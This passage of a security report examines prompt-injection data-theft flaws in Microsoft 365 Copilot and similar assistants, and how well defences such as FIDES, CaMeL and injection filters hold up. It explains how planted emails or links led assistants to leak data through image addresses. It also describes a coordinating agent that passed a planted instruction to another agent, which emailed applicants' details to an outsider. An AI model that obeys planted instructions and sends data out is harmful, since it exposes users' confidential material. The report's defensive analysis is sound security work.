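FIRST designed CVSS to rate individual vulnerabilities. For attacks that combine several, FIRST suggests scoring each flaw separately and also calculating a score for the chain from the easiest way in and the worst resulting harm. SearchLeak began with a click and leaked confidential mail, so this method could well give 6.5 again.

Listing each flaw separately would have been more useful than giving one combined score. Microsoft's record doesn't mention Bing's image search, so developers of other pages that accept images from Bing get no warning. On its own, the image search would probably have scored low, because fetching a picture from an outside address reveals no secret. An inherited vulnerability can therefore remain a low priority for repair until an assistant can be made to leak data through it.

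The base score also has to be the same for every customer, but the harm depends on what the victim can read. Companies can adjust for this in CVSS by rating how much confidentiality matters to them. For SearchLeak, a low rating would reduce the score from 6.5 to 4.7, and a high one would raise it to 8.3. Few other choices in the formula change the score as much. Only the customer can set this rating, which requires knowing which files its employees can open.

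FIRST also tells analysts to count only harm they are confident the attacker can cause. In its example, a web server that reveals an administrator's password scores 7.5 for the disclosure alone, because the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker can reach a sign-in page. By the same reasoning, stealing a security code through SearchLeak counts only as a loss of confidentiality, even if the attacker could use the code to take over an account.

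Dark Reading's *CVSS 4.0 Offers Significantly More Patching Context* explains that this newer version rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to connected systems. Separate ratings would suit a Copilot flaw that exposes mail and files, but they still wouldn't identify the services used to get the data out.

### Repairs that customers don't install

Microsoft fixed all three flaws, EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the preview, on its own servers. In its SearchLeak record, it tells customers that they don't need to do anything and that it published the entry "to provide further transparency". Fixing flaws on the server has a large advantage over ordinary updates, which some organisations install months late, because no customer is left running the old version once Microsoft has distributed the fix.

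Customers give up some control in return. They can't postpone a change that disrupts their work or properly test whether it fixes the flaw. A security team could repeat a published attack on its own accounts, but if the attack failed, the team wouldn't know whether Microsoft had fixed the flaw or only set a filter to block the published wording.

Customers also find it hard to work out when they were at risk. The EchoLeak record has a dash in place of the affected version numbers. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212* (2025) nevertheless advises readers to make sure Copilot is "updated to the version released in May 2025 or later", which customers cannot do.

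Microsoft generally announces such a flaw only after fixing it. It reserved SearchLeak's identifier on 30 April 2026 and published the record on 4 June, so by then it had known about the problem for at least five weeks. An earlier warning would have let cautious companies switch off the search page, but it would also have told attackers where to look. That is a good reason for silence during the repair but a weaker one afterwards, when customers need details to check their records and Microsoft gives them only one sentence.

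Some flaws get no public record. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would publish CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install. A hosted flaw that Microsoft rates lower might never appear in the list, which may explain why flaws with middling scores appear there with a "Critical" label.

Permiso's flaw was rated only "Important", but it also affected apps on users' devices, so customers had updates to install. They could check whether they had installed them by using the version numbers in GCVE (2026).

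### What a study of 41 flaws found about repairs

Microsoft hasn't published its repairs, so the best evidence on how hard such flaws are to fix comes from open-source software. For *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 components covered by a bug bounty programme for AI software. Five researchers then checked by hand whether exploiting each one required the language model to act.

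Only 41 met that test, which the study calls "LLM-in-the-loop". Another 75, the majority of those in software built around language models, were conventional security bugs that didn't depend on a model's behaviour, such as one that lets an outsider read a server's files through an ordinary request. The study classed the remaining 2,772 as unrelated to language models.

The 41 flaws were mostly in the code that receives the model's output:

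| What the software did with the model's output | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Ran it as program code or a calculation | 20 |
| Ran it as a database query | 7 |
| Let it choose or control a tool | 7 |
| Displayed it as a web page or formatted text | 4 |
| Parsed it or passed it to another function | 3 |

EchoLeak and SearchLeak would belong in the fourth row, with the flaws in displaying output. That row is small, but the study covers developers' components, many of which exist to run code or query databases. A productivity suite displays far more text than it runs as code, so its flaws probably don't follow the same proportions.

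Of the 41 flaws, 51.2% were rated critical, a larger share than among conventional vulnerabilities. The paper gives that gap as 30.3% in one place and 35.1% in another. A high share is plausible because so many of the flaws let an attacker run code, but the ratings could be disputed in the same ways as EchoLeak's.

The researchers then had AI agents try to repair the flaws, using 20 combinations of five agent programs and four models. They checked whether each patch blocked several variants of the attack and whether the software still worked. The agents' success rate on the first attempt was 10.8% lower on average than for conventional flaws. Sixteen of the 20 combinations repaired no flaws in at least one of three categories: database queries, tool use and displayed output.

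The set has only four display flaws, so a score of zero means four failures, which isn't strong evidence about that category. How the patches failed is more informative. On average, 72.3% of them passed only the security tests or only the functional tests, which means an agent could stop the attack by breaking the feature, or keep the feature and leave the attack working.

Microsoft's engineers have the same problem with images in Copilot's answers. Because they know the product, they may well do better than the agents in the study, but the return of the Bing route in ReLeak suggests they find it difficult too.

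### What the audit log records

After Microsoft announces a flaw, customers can check whether anyone used it against them, mainly by searching the audit log in Purview. An entry for Copilot normally includes the user, the time, the app and the files Copilot drew on. It doesn't include the text of the question or answer, which investigators have to look for in the copy the suite saves in the user's mailbox, provided the company's retention rules haven't deleted it.

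In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found that if Copilot summarised a document without linking to it in the answer, Copilot's audit log might not show that it had read the document. A dishonest employee could have used this to read files without leaving the usual record, and ordinary users could have caused the same gap by accident. Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" and fixed it that August, but issued no CVE, so many customers probably never learned that their older logs might be incomplete.

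The gap could also affect investigations of EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed three months earlier. The attacker's email contained an instruction for Copilot to leave the email out of the references in its answer. If the log depended on those references, it might omit the email too, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Even a complete log would show little evidence of these attacks, because Copilot routinely reads employees' mail and the request that carries the data out comes from Microsoft's own server. The saved conversation might be more useful, since Copilot's answer could still contain the web address with the stolen text in it, but an investigator would have to know what to search for.

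### Whether attackers have used these flaws

There is no public evidence that anyone used EchoLeak, SearchLeak or the preview flaw against a real victim. Researchers found all three and reported them to Microsoft, which recorded no exploitation of SearchLeak and said EchoLeak had affected no customers. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) also found no evidence of real attacks with EchoLeak.

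CISA's entries also list exploitation as "none" for each flaw, but the agency made these assessments within three days of publication. Its SearchLeak assessment dates from 6 June 2026, before Varonis had described the attack. It therefore doesn't cover what happened after the details came out, and it isn't much evidence about the months before, when hardly anybody knew what to look for.

Automated forecasts are no more helpful. The EchoLeak record includes a November 2026 estimate that attackers had a 7.2% chance of exploiting the flaw within 30 days, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities. Microsoft had removed the flaw eighteen months earlier. The estimate probably reflects how much people have written about EchoLeak.

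How much a lack of reported thefts tells us depends on how often victims would notice. Suppose, for illustration, that one theft in twenty becomes public. If attackers had carried out 100 thefts, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 0.6%, so the lack of reports would be good evidence against a campaign of that size. With five thefts, the chance would be 77%. A lack of reports can therefore make mass exploitation unlikely, but it is almost no evidence against a few careful attacks on chosen targets.

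Microsoft, unlike its customers, can search its own servers for the outgoing requests, so its statement that EchoLeak affected nobody deserves more weight than the customers' silence. But Microsoft hasn't said how it checked or how far back its records went.

Microsoft and the security companies that report these flaws have opposing commercial interests. Varonis, Permiso, Noma and Cato sell security products, and giving a flaw a frightening name and a video helps to sell them. Microsoft sells Copilot and benefits if customers think the danger has passed. Both sides agree that these flaws existed and needed fixing, so there is little reason to doubt it. The security companies' claims about how easily an attack works in an ordinary company deserve more caution.

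Investigators could trace the thefts that used Drift's tokens partly because Salesforce's logs survived. An attack through Copilot would have left victims much less evidence, so Copilot probably accounts for more of the harm than the known cases show, though nobody outside Microsoft can estimate how much more.

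## Defences in the platform, the assistant and the organisation

An attack such as EchoLeak can be stopped at several points, but no single party controls them all. Microsoft and Google run the underlying services and can repair a weakness there for every customer at once. The engineers who build the assistant decide what it may do after reading text from an untrusted source. A customer can change its own permissions, labels and connected apps, but not the vendor's code.

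### Repairs in the platform

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks all depended on a Microsoft server that fetched an address the attacker chose. Varonis advises security teams to review the domains a page trusts and to treat any that fetch addresses for users as a possible route for data theft. For Copilot, only Microsoft can act on such a review, because it writes the page's CSP.

Shutting down these services would also remove link previews and searches by image. Microsoft could instead move the fetching to a separate domain and leave that domain off Copilot's list. Teams could then still build previews, but images in Copilot's answers could not use the service. This would not have stopped the ReLeak attack that used a saved document, because OneDrive and SharePoint sent the data out without a browser. To prevent that attack, Microsoft would have to stop its background processing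 from opening outside addresses, and some documents would presumably lose their previews.

Sanitising an answer before the browser displays it closes the gap that SearchLeak exploited, but adds a short delay. It does not help if the software wrongly classifies an address as safe, as it might with a Bing address.

Separate credentials for AI services, like Google's new keys for Gemini, stop older keys from gaining new access, but developers have to replace or restrict keys in working software. Separate credentials don't protect tokens like those stolen from Drift, which customers had created to give an app access to their data.

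Safer sharing defaults would reduce oversharing. If new sites excluded company-wide groups unless the owner added them, fewer salary files would be open to everyone. But employees would have to request access more often, and old sites would keep their permissions until somebody reviewed them.

In its overview of these defences, Microsoft also lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods". Ordinary code does this blocking, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. But it covers only known methods, and the ReLeak researchers found new ones.

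### Labelling text by its origin

The assistant's developers can mark which text came from outside. Microsoft uses Spotlighting, which marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can more easily tell it apart from the user's request. Reddy and Gujral similarly suggest putting tags around outside text and instructing the model never to follow commands inside them.

In both cases the defence works only if the model acts on the marking. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on simulated tasks such as paying bills and booking hotels. Its version of Spotlighting reduced the success rate of a well-known attack on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, only from 59% to 52%. Microsoft's version may work better, but it depends on the model in the same way.

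Information-flow control uses labels differently. Software outside the model keeps track of them and blocks forbidden actions, whatever the model has decided to do. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft design of this kind called FIDES. It works in four steps:

1. When a tool reads an item, such as an email, the software gives it a label with two parts. One part records whether the item is trusted, and the other lists who may read it.
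2. When the model produces text from several items, the text gets the strictest combination of their labels. A single untrusted item makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every item may read the result.
3. Before a tool runs, the software compares the labels with a policy. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if everything that led to it was trusted. The policy can be looser for a message, which may also go out if all its recipients are allowed to read the contents.
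4. If the check fails, the tool doesn't run.

If R₁ and R₂ are the sets of people allowed to read two items, only the people in both sets, R₁ ∩ R₂, may read a text based on both items. The text may go to a group only if every member is in R₁ ∩ R₂.

With these steps alone, a single outside email would make the whole conversation untrusted and block most useful actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables. The main model, called the planner, receives only the variable's name and can pass it to a tool without reading the contents. If the text needs summarising, a second model with no access to tools writes the summary to another variable. Simon Willison proposed this division of work between two models in 2023.

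Sometimes the planner needs a fact about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. It can limit the second model's output to yes or no. An attacker who wrote the email might influence that answer, but a single yes or no is too short to carry an instruction.

### An outside email and an image request

Suppose a finance manager asks an assistant, "What is left to do before we announce the merger?" The assistant retrieves the internal merger plan and an email from a stranger, and the model reads both. Under the rules of FIDES, the labels would be as follows:

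| Item | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's question | Yes | Anyone |
| The merger plan | Yes | The manager, the chief executive and the lawyer |
| The stranger's email | No | The stranger and the manager |
| An answer based on all three | No | The manager |

The model follows instructions hidden in the email. It writes a normal answer but adds an image whose address points to the stranger's server and contains the signing date. Loading the image would send the date to the stranger, so the policy treats loading it as sending the stranger a message.

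That message fails both tests because the stranger is not a permitted reader of the answer, and the assistant decided to include the image when its context contained untrusted text. The software removes the image before the browser can request it, without having to recognise the email as an attack, and the manager still sees the written answer.

FIDES checks tool calls, and in their tests Costa and colleagues treated answers to the user as harmless. That assumption would be wrong for Copilot, because EchoLeak and SearchLeak both leaked data through the displayed answer. A developer using FIDES in Copilot would therefore have to make its checks earlier, which Costa and colleagues say the software allows.

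The defence also depends on how the policy labels the destination. If the image's address pointed to Bing and the policy treated Bing as a safe internal service, the request would pass the test for permitted readers, and Bing would forward the date to the stranger. Information-flow control can therefore fail in the same way as Copilot's CSP, unless Microsoft repairs the fetch service or labels it as a route to the public internet.

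### What FIDES costs in usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none against FIDES with them switched on. The 21 succeeded because, without the policies, the planner could read untrusted text and act on it.

The researchers' labelling helps explain the zero. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every attack in advance. A company would have to choose labels without knowing the attacks. If it trusted all email from a regular supplier, for example, an attacker who took over the supplier's account would get past the policy.

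An ordinary agent with policies also blocked every attack. The advantage of FIDES was that it usually completed more work under those restrictions, as the share of tasks completed with no attack present shows:

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

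Part of the loss occurred because the model sometimes confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. Other failures are intended, because some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

FIDES also offers little protection against planted text that changes the wording of a result without changing the agent's actions or leaking data. Costa and colleagues didn't count this as a successful attack, but Permiso's fake security alert and the forged sales report in the ConfusedPilot experiments both did their damage through wording. A stricter policy could keep untrusted text out of answers altogether, but then the assistant couldn't summarise a customer's email.

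### CaMeL and agents that call other agents

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates instructions from data more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but no retrieved content. It writes a short program that sets out every step, such as finding the meeting notes, summarising them and sending the summary to a named colleague. A second model, without tools, writes the summary. The software that runs the program tracks the origin of each piece of data and checks it against the security policy before every tool call.

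Instructions in the notes could distort the summary, but they couldn't add a step that sends it to somebody else, because the planning model finishes the program before the system opens the notes. But CaMeL has trouble with requests such as "do what this email asks", because the planner can't determine the necessary steps in advance. FIDES is more flexible because it lets its planner read a variable, but it then treats the context as untrusted and blocks many actions.

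*AutoDojo* independently tests CaMeL on the travel, banking and Slack tasks, but not the office ones. Across five models, at most 1.8% of attacks succeeded, even when another model kept rewriting them to get past the defence. But when nobody was attacking, the agents completed only 26% to 53% of their tasks with CaMeL, compared with 63% to 90% without a defence.

CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, which companies that deploy it also have to trust. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance how information will flow, and recommends a language with security labels built in.

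Defences can also fail when one agent hands work to another, as Gemini's orchestrator does with its specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents handled it safely as data, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treats such requests as trusted, so it followed the planted instruction by also emailing the applicants' details to an outsider.

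One proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents in separate channels. In benchmark tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and none with multi-CaMeL. The improvement from 0.2% to zero is small, but the example with the applicants shows that a system can still be insecure when each of its agents is secure. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the drop was modest for the strongest models.

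### Designs that interrupt the user less

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like these exaggerate how much information-flow control hinders agents. Those tests counted a blocked action as a failure but let the unprotected agent do anything without asking. Many real agents ask the user to approve consequential actions, so a fairer measure is how much work an agent completes without interrupting anyone.

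The protected agents complete more tasks without an interruption. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24% of AgentDojo tasks uninterrupted, compared with 50% for FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, then built a successor called PRUDENTIA, which completed 59%. Its planner has access to the policies, so it can choose steps that comply with them rather than propose steps that the software will block.

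PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. This should reduce the risk that people approve requests without reading them. But users can vouch only for what they see, and an attacker can hide text in an email. The researchers assumed that a person would notice and stop an attack, and left the design of the approval screen for later work.

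Other 2026 designs track the influence of untrusted text more finely. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which follows that influence through both models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether it has reached a sensitive detail such as a recipient's address. ROPE accepts a sensitive detail only if it can trace that detail back to the user. In *AutoDojo*, ROPE lowered the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed only from 67% to 60%, and no more than 6.4% of attacks succeeded against any model on the AgentDojo tasks. Several of the researchers who ran that test also created ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

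### AgentRedBench and the case for better filters

Filters are attractive because a vendor can add one to an existing assistant without redesigning it. *PromptArmor* (2025), which describes a filter with the same name as the security company, reports that 55% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with GPT-4.1 as the filter.

In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) argue for filters trained on business data. Their benchmark has 215 scenarios across 24 simulated services, including Gmail, Google Drive, SharePoint, Teams and Salesforce. In each scenario, one model writes an attack suited to the service, and the software plants it in that service. The agent under test then handles an ordinary request, and another model judges the result. The attacking model gets up to five attempts and can use the judge's comments to improve the next one.

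The attacks exploit details that the user's request leaves out. If a user asks the agent to email a summary to "the account owner", for example, a planted note in the customer's record might supply a different address. Without a filter, these attacks succeeded at least partly in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of eight models, and in 81% against Gemini 3 Flash, the least resistant.

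These percentages are higher than a random set of scenarios would produce, because Dingeto and Leeney kept only those in which an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. They put more weight on the ranking of the models, but the selection biases that against Haiku too. Haiku failed in 79.5% of these scenarios, yet fewer than 2% of attacks worked on it in *AutoDojo*, even without a defence, so a vendor could make the same model look safe or unsafe by choosing the test.

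Dingeto and Leeney, who work at StackOne Technologies, also trained AgentRedGuard, a small classifier that inspects what a service returns before the agent reads it. Most open-source filters learn from chat conversations, but this one learned from emails, calendar entries, customer records and similar material. On attacks that had worked without it, AgentRedGuard reduced the success rate from 86–88% to 10–11% for three models. It also caught 99% of attacks in four services left out of its training.

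AgentRedGuard raised no false alarms on 110 realistic harmless items. That is encouraging, but with so few items the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.7%. A company that receives 50,000 outside emails a day could then have up to 1,350 of them wrongly excluded from its assistant's answers.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers tested the filter by replaying attacks written without the filter in place. They say the attacks share surface features, such as references to audit logs, that a small classifier can learn. An attacker who knew about the filter could leave those features out. The filter caught 82–89% of attacks of a type missing from its training data, so it had learned more than a few phrases, but the test did not include an attacker who kept trying to get past it.

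### Whether filters can be enough

Filters perform much worse against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences of various kinds. Against most of them, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded in most of the defences' original tests. Several of these researchers also designed CaMeL, so they have a stake in the alternative to filters.

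*AutoDojo* found the same weakness with much less effort. The PIGuard filter blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% succeeded after another model had rewritten them. Filters can also reduce an agent's usefulness more than other defences do. PIGuard cut the share of tasks completed from 67% to 44%, a greater loss than with ROPE, because it removed harmless text that the agent needed.

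Attacks are also less likely to succeed when the user's request is specific. With PIGuard in place, 54% of the rewritten attacks succeeded when the user left the action open, as in "do all the tasks on my list", but only 17% did when the user specified everything. Ma and colleagues explain that an attack on an open request can look like ordinary data, so a filter that searches for instructions may miss it. In AgentRedBench, too, when users set explicit limits, such as "update only the description", at most 2% of attacks that tried to exceed them succeeded.

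For data theft, this evidence favours changing the design, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and an attacker sends 100 different emails, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. Information-flow control applies the same rule to every email, so repeated attempts should not raise the chance of success, provided that the labels and policies are right.

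Filters are still useful against crude attacks and against misleading text, which information-flow control mostly lets through. Microsoft uses both filters and fixed rules, and its overview lists new design patterns under research. Copilot lacks a general rule about what information it may send out after reading a stranger's message, and relies instead on a growing list of blocked routes.

### What an organisation can change

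Administrators can limit what the assistant finds, even though they can't redesign it. Excluding an overshared SharePoint site from Copilot's searches protects it from both curious employees and planted instructions, because Copilot can't reveal a file it can't retrieve. However, Copilot also stops using the site to answer people who need it, and employees' mailboxes remain searchable.

In Workspace, turning off Gemini's access to Gmail would keep strangers' emails out of most answers, but it would also remove one of the main reasons to have the assistant.

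A data loss prevention rule is more selective, but it depends on employees or software adding the right labels and on Copilot applying the rule. In early 2026, Copilot failed to do so for some emails. Companies should therefore test their rules regularly with harmless labelled emails, including one in Sent Items.

Administrators should also review which outside apps employees have connected. Both suites let them block an app or require approval before anyone uses it. Approval takes time and will annoy people who want to try a new tool. It also can't prevent a break-in at an approved vendor, but granting apps narrow permissions and revoking the tokens of unused apps limit the damage.

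These controls would have made a large difference to some of the known incidents and attacks and very little to others:

| Incident or attack | Could a customer setting have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Salary file open to all staff (invented example) | Yes, by correcting the site's permissions or excluding it from Copilot |
| Maps keys that opened Gemini | Yes, by restricting each key to Maps |
| Context.ai's stolen token at Vercel | Yes, by blocking the app |
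| Theft of Drift's tokens | Only in part, by giving Drift narrower permissions |
| Miggo's calendar invitation | Only in part, by accepting events from known senders only |
| ReLeak | Unclear |
| Permiso's phishing message | No, customers needed Microsoft's fixes |
| EchoLeak and SearchLeak | No, except by switching off the feature |

After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added ways to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Such an option might have blocked the email that started each ReLeak attack, but Cato's published findings don't show whether it would have. It would not have helped against SearchLeak, because the instructions arrived in a link.

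When no setting can stop an attack, customers depend on Microsoft to fix the flaw on its own servers. They can still prepare for an investigation by keeping audit logs and saved Copilot conversations long enough to cover the months between a flaw's discovery and its announcement. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, so a company that deleted conversations after 90 days would have lost much of the evidence before it knew to look for it. Keeping conversations longer also adds risk, because they contain confidential material that an intruder could steal.
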